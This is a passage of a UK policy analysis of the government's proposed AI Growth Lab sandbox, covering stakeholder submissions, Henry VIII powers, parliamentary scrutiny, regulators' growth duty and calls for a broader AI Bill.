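The Institute for the Future of Work welcomed the red line on employment law but would let the Lab test changes to the rules on redundancy and consultation under suitable conditions. Its case studies suggest that these rules may discourage employers from redesigning jobs early, and it wants to see whether different rules would lead to better jobs as well as more innovation. Unions could reasonably reply that redundancy consultation is the kind of protection the red line is meant to preserve.

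IFOW's more important point is that protections depend on each other. It notes that workers rely partly on data protection law to get the information they need to use their rights under equality law. If a pilot of recruitment software suspended a disclosure rule, equality law would be unchanged, but a rejected applicant might no longer be able to find out how the software had scored candidates. This is a good argument for Which?'s longer list, although IFOW does not ask for it.

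The institute thinks the Lab should try out new laws as well as suspend old ones. It suggests a legal basis for sharing more information inside firms, because its research found that poor information flow made firms less efficient. For monitoring pilots, it recommends an impact assessment that covers effects on jobs, which it says is in line with what the Trades Union Congress has asked for.

The institute would cross DSIT's red line on intellectual property to improve oversight. It wants the Lab to admit firms only if they give up any intellectual property protection that would stop the Lab from examining their systems. A licence that required confidential disclosure could probably achieve the same thing without suspending the law.

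BILETA, an association of technology-law academics, also sees intellectual property law as an obstacle, but for developers. It complains that UK law has no exception for text and data mining (using software to copy and analyse large amounts of material) for commercial purposes. Copyright owners would presumably want the red line to prevent such an exception.

BILETA would combine looser rules in some areas with stricter corporate liability. Its model is the offence of failure to prevent fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that offence, a large organisation is liable if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A similar rule for AI would presumably require a company to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, so victims would not have to work out what went wrong inside an opaque system.

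BILETA also wants legal protection, or safe harbours, for "red teaming", in which researchers attack high-risk models to find their weaknesses. This would be an unusual use of a sandbox, because relaxing the law for those researchers could make products safer. As one reason for caution, BILETA cites evidence that AI systems had a 10.7% higher error rate for certain racial groups.

### Whether close supervision is enough

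DSIT's general answer to worries about harm is close supervision, backed by the power to end a pilot. It also expects the Lab to bring AI expertise to regulators that lack it. Supervision should work reasonably well for delivery robots, because people would soon notice if one kept running into pedestrians. But if software that reads medical scans missed tumours, the errors might not come to light for months, by which time it could have read thousands of scans.

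A radiology pilot would therefore need a way to find errors early, such as having radiologists re-read a random sample of scans. DSIT's plan allows for that, since each licence would set its own monitoring. But more re-reading means less time saved, so a firm that wants to show efficiency gains would have a reason to argue for a small sample. Responsible AI UK is stricter and wants safety standards to stay intact wherever harm could be irreversible.

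Jane Smith, chief data and AI officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the software company ThoughtSpot, told ITPro that she welcomed the cross-economy approach. But she asked whether the Lab would amount to "beta testing in live production", with the real world as the test environment, and saw a risk of "the appearance of safety over actual safety".

DSIT proposed live testing, which shows how a product performs with real users, but a successful pilot could still be misleading. The Royal College of Radiologists points out that an AI tool's performance can change with the local population, the imaging equipment and software updates. A tool that did well under close supervision in a few hospitals might do worse elsewhere, particularly in hospitals with different scanners and fewer staff to check its work.

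## Who would control the power to change the law

Ministers normally have to obey an Act of Parliament until Parliament changes it. Under the government's plan, they could suspend legal requirements by secondary legislation, and if a pilot went well, they might make the change permanent in the same way. Some supporters of the Lab object to making changes permanent like this. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, wants the government to run trials but opposes fast-tracking permanent changes after successful ones.

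### Where Parliament would vote

Henry VIII powers let ministers amend an Act without a new Act. They are named after the king whose Statute of Proclamations of 1539 gave many royal proclamations the force of law. Modern Acts often contain these powers, many of them for minor jobs such as updating cross-references. The sandbox powers could go much further, because ministers could set aside the substance of an Act, even if only temporarily.

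Some pilots would not need such a power. The rule that a trained person must interpret an X-ray is in regulations, which the government last amended in 2024 without a new Act. But one obstacle to delivery robots is the Highways Act 1835, which makes it an offence to drive a carriage on the pavement. To legalise the robots permanently, Parliament would have to change the law or let ministers do it.

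| Step | What Parliament could do | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The Bill | Debate, amend, and pass or reject it | Which laws ministers could never change |
| Creating a sandbox | Accept or reject the secondary legislation | The voting procedure and the maximum length of a trial |
| Licensing firms | Nothing, under DSIT's outline | How much the government would publish about each licence |
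| Making a change permanent | Accept or reject secondary legislation, or amend a Bill if ministers chose that route | The procedure, and what ministers would have to show first |

Secondary legislation usually follows one of two procedures. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to vote in favour, while the negative procedure lets the change stand unless one House votes against it, usually within 40 days. Neither DSIT's call for evidence nor the government's pamphlet, *Regulatory sandboxes*, specifies which procedure ministers would use for permanent changes.

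Neither procedure normally lets MPs or peers amend the text. An MP who wanted to allow delivery robots, but with a lower speed limit than ministers proposed, would have to accept the ministers' version or vote against the whole text. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, criticised powers in an online safety law for the same reason.

The Hansard Society describes Bills that contain powers rather than policy as "skeleton" legislation. The Regulating for Growth Bill could easily be one, since ministers would decide after it passed which laws to suspend and for whom. A precise list of red lines in the Bill would limit that freedom, and the courts could enforce it because they can quash secondary legislation that exceeds the powers in an Act. They would find it much harder to hold ministers to an assurance in a press release.

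### Whether a successful trial should change the law quickly

The plan for permanent changes has drawn the sharpest criticism in Parliament. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said the sandbox plan "risks becoming a Henry VIII power grab". He had not seen the Bill's text, but he found the government's stated intention alarming enough.

Chris Carr hopes the power will be as broad as Clement-Jones fears. The briefing notes for the King's Speech said the Bill would allow successful changes to become permanent quickly. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentary for the Long Finance website, wrote that this "sounds like the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and added, "I rather hope it is". Carr declares an interest because he spent three years developing proposals for a Bill that would have given ministers wide powers over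 regulators' duties and enforcement.

Carr argues that Parliament has too little time to keep Acts up to date with technology. The Department for Transport proposed a Bill on e-scooters years ago, but they are still illegal on public roads and pavements. The authorities must either prosecute riders or ignore lawbreaking, and Carr thinks both are bad for a country that prides itself on the rule of law.

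Carr does not mention one exception, rental e-scooters, which have been legal on roads in trial areas since 2020. Ministers have repeatedly extended the trials. This supports Carr's point, since years of testing have not led to a permanent law, but it also suggests that a time limit may be a weak constraint if ministers can keep extending it.

Parliament had a similar argument over the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which covers product safety and measurement. According to Carr, the Lords committee on delegated powers repeatedly criticised the Bill's powers as too broad. Carr argues that this criticism made the Act less flexible, so Parliament will have to replace it sooner.

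In a Commons speech recorded in Hansard's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2025), a critic reminded Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, that in opposition he had said delegated powers carried "a risk of abuse by the Executive". The speaker also cited a lecture in which the Attorney General had criticised Henry VIII powers. Reynolds appears to be running the business department again, judging by the Treasury's September announcement, so he may face the same quotation when defending the sandbox powers.

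Not everyone who supports Henry VIII powers wants lighter regulation. In the June debate, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said ministers should use the powers if necessary to make AI safer. He wanted Parliament to turn the AI Security Institute into an independent statutory body, which could advise on whether AI systems designed by other AI systems were safe to use or should be banned.

Public consultation may matter as much as the vote in Parliament. The Royal College of Nursing prefers the ordinary process for changing health regulations partly because it includes consultation, and the Royal Statistical Society has also called for scrutiny. But in September HM Treasury announced that ministers had been told public consultations "are not always required" and had encouraged departments to find other ways of getting views.

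The Treasury's example was cat microchipping. In 2019, 99% of respondents to a call for evidence supported requiring it for cats, as for dogs, but the government held two more consultations and the rule did not take effect until June 2024. However, ministers made the change by secondary legislation, so giving them power to change the law without an Act would not have prevented the delay.

Consultation before a permanent change would also give ministers information that a pilot cannot. A trial of delivery robots in one town would show whether they hit pedestrians there, but ministers would learn less from it about what would happen if ten companies put robots on the same pavement, or how blind people elsewhere would manage. An impact assessment could cover some of this, provided ministers had to publish it before the vote.

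The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 is an existing model for a middle course. It lets ministers amend Acts to reduce regulatory burdens, but they must first consult and be satisfied that the change does not remove any necessary protection. Parliamentary committees can insist on a stricter procedure, under which ministers must consider comments on a draft before asking for a final vote.

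Similar conditions on the Lab would address much of Clement-Jones's worry. Changing the law would then take longer than Carr wants, but probably still less time than waiting for a new Act. Evidence from a pilot might also shorten the consultation, since respondents would have results to discuss.

### Who BCS wants to run the Lab

BCS told DSIT that it preferred a Lab run by central government, with support from regulators, to one led by a different regulator for each sandbox. It thought central government was better placed to bring regulators together and give firms a single point of entry. Under its proposal, regulators would lend staff to the Lab so that it could draw on their specialist knowledge. Penketh compiled the submission, which drew on the views of four BCS fellows.

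Cost was another reason. BCS expects many pilots to need large cloud-computing companies to host their models, and small firms may not be able to afford that hosting. It thinks the government could negotiate access for these firms and include the Lab's costs in existing programme budgets.

BCS advised against an independent institute because its costs might be opaque and it might lack regulators' growing expertise in AI. BCS fellows were not entirely settled on this, and they also discussed using a neutral body, such as the National Physical Laboratory or the research funder UK Research and Innovation, if the central model proved unsuitable.

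A central Lab would have a conflict of interest, because the government would promote the scheme, choose the participants, judge the results and propose the permanent changes to the law. A regulator might be more detached, although BCS feared that vested interests could take over sandboxes confined to one sector.

BCS's proposals for oversight would reduce the conflict. It wanted a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, and a public register of each pilot's scope, safeguards and main findings. The Lab would keep decision logs that auditors could check. Some test results would stay private, in case firms used them to game the tests or attackers used them to find weaknesses.

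BCS did not select parliamentary scrutiny of temporary changes from DSIT's list. It would involve Parliament only when the Lab proposed permanent changes "beyond the sandbox's remit". But it told DSIT that a successful pilot would not justify streamlined powers to make changes permanent.

This combination makes sense if the temporary changes are small. Penketh reports that BCS's experts wanted "procedural and reversible" changes, such as longer deadlines for notifying a regulator or supervised experiments with synthetic data. BCS would also let firms try different ways of explaining an opaque model's output. Parliament probably does not need to debate each of these changes.

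Leaving Parliament out is harder to justify for DSIT's more ambitious examples. Ministers could easily restore the rule requiring a person to interpret X-rays, but that would not help a patient whose tumour the software had already missed. A sensible compromise would be to require an affirmative vote for any sandbox that suspended a safety rule, and a lighter procedure for those that suspended only paperwork requirements.

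BCS may be relaxed about temporary changes partly because it thinks the Lab will need few of them. It expected the Lab to make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, but its experts saw few outright legal barriers. They thought the main benefit would be quick, consistent advice from regulators, particularly on using personal data to train models. BCS also disagreed with DSIT on intellectual property, preferring agreements with participants to a blanket red line.

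In the same submission, BCS warned that a central Lab could be slow, bureaucratic and "elitist", and that its remit could become so broad that the work never finished. BCS wanted named case officers, limits on how many projects one company could run at once, and fair scheduling so that large firms did not crowd out small ones. The government could meet most of these demands without putting anything in the Bill.

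BCS also wanted the Lab to take account of the EU's AI Act, including its rules on sandboxes, data quality and cybersecurity. UK ministers could excuse a firm from a British rule during a pilot, but the firm would still have to meet European rules to sell the same product in the EU, so the exemption might save an exporter little work.

BCS supported its case for oversight with an August 2025 YouGov survey of more than 2,200 UK adults. Half thought an independent professional body such as BCS should be responsible for high ethical and technical standards in IT, while 46% chose the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator. The survey was not about the Lab, and BCS has an interest in the most popular answer. The results are better evidence that people want several bodies involved than that they want central government in charge.

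In oral evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the business minister Blair McDougall later said he expected "the regulators' uses" of sandboxing to feature AI heavily. He suggested autonomous ships and clinical trials in cancer research as possible uses. His wording may hint at a regulator-led model, but he was answering a question about investment and regulation and may not have chosen his words with the Lab's structure in mind.

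### The growth duty and regulators' independence

A Lab run by regulators might not be very independent of ministers either. Pinsent Masons explains in its note on the Bill that ministers could give regulators "strategic steers" on how to support growth and innovation. Regulators would also have to report on how well they had carried out their strengthened growth duty. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, names the Health and Safety Executive as one regulator the duty would cover, and City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* adds Natural England and the Environment Agency.

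These summaries describe the government's intentions for clients, but the legal effect will depend on the Bill's wording. A regulator that must "have regard" to growth has to consider it but can still decide that safety matters more. The briefing notes refer to "elevating consideration of growth" without undermining regulators' core objectives. City AM also quotes a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth", which sounds stronger. If the Act used "prioritise", a company might have a better chance of challenging a regulator that refused to support its pilot.

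Ministers' steers could matter more to the Lab than the duty does. If ministers told the Health and Safety Executive to support factory robotics, its inspectors might still have doubts about a particular pilot. The inspectors would keep their safety duties, but their managers would know that ministers expected results and would read the next report.

Carr doubts that the strengthened duty would change many decisions. Officials who tried to count Natural England's existing duties gave up at 400, according to Carr, and former heads of the water and energy regulators said they had so many duties that they could justify almost anything. Carr thinks that most regulators already support growth as far as the law and their budgets allow, and that another duty would mainly add complexity.

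*AI*, by the charity Glitch, argues that the government should be regulating to prevent human rights abuses but has instead told regulators to encourage growth. It contrasts the Regulating for Growth Bill with the AI Bill that Glitch had expected ministers to develop.

### The case for a single AI Bill

Lord Holmes also wants an AI Bill, although he welcomed the Lab when he questioned the government about it on 26 March. In the June debate he argued that existing law leaves too many people without a remedy. His first example was young job applicants who do not know that AI rejected them. He wants Parliament to put common principles, such as transparency and accountability, into law for every sector, and wants businesses to appoint officers responsible for their use of AI.

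He also asked Baroness Lloyd, the minister, what would happen in an area with no competent regulator. The question applies to the Lab too, because a regulator-led sandbox would need a regulator to lead it. A central Lab could fill the gap during a pilot, but no specialist regulator would oversee the product if it later went on general sale.

Lloyd defended the government's preference for regulating AI through existing regulators, which she said understood the risks and competition in their sectors. According to Hansard, the government had written to 19 regulators in January asking them to publish plans to enable safe AI innovation. She presented the sandbox powers as an example of regulation that supports growth.

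The Conservative peer Lord Harper pressed her on why the government had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate on AI more broadly. He proposed a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, which would meet some of Holmes's demands without creating a single AI regulator, which Harper did not want. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supported part of Holmes's diagnosis, finding that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and that gaps could leave people without redress.

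Holmes's approach would let MPs and peers consider new protections in the same Bill as the power to relax old ones, and refuse to grant that power without the protections. But an AI Bill covering every sector would probably take longer to write and pass, and the sandbox powers for medicines and ships would have to go in separate legislation.

Addressing Lord Hunt's concern about superintelligent AI would require a different kind of law. In the March Hansard exchange, he said legislation was needed to prevent some developments because people might lose control of defence and security systems.

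The government has not ruled out such restrictions. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". If the government decided on an AI Bill, the Cabinet Office and the business department would have to agree how the bill would fit with the sandbox powers.

Parliament may also have to consider those powers without seeing what people told DSIT, because Narayan left open in a June answer on Parallel Parliament whether the government would publish a response. Without one, MPs and peers would not know which laws firms asked ministers to suspend, or how many respondents, like BCS, opposed a faster route to permanent change.
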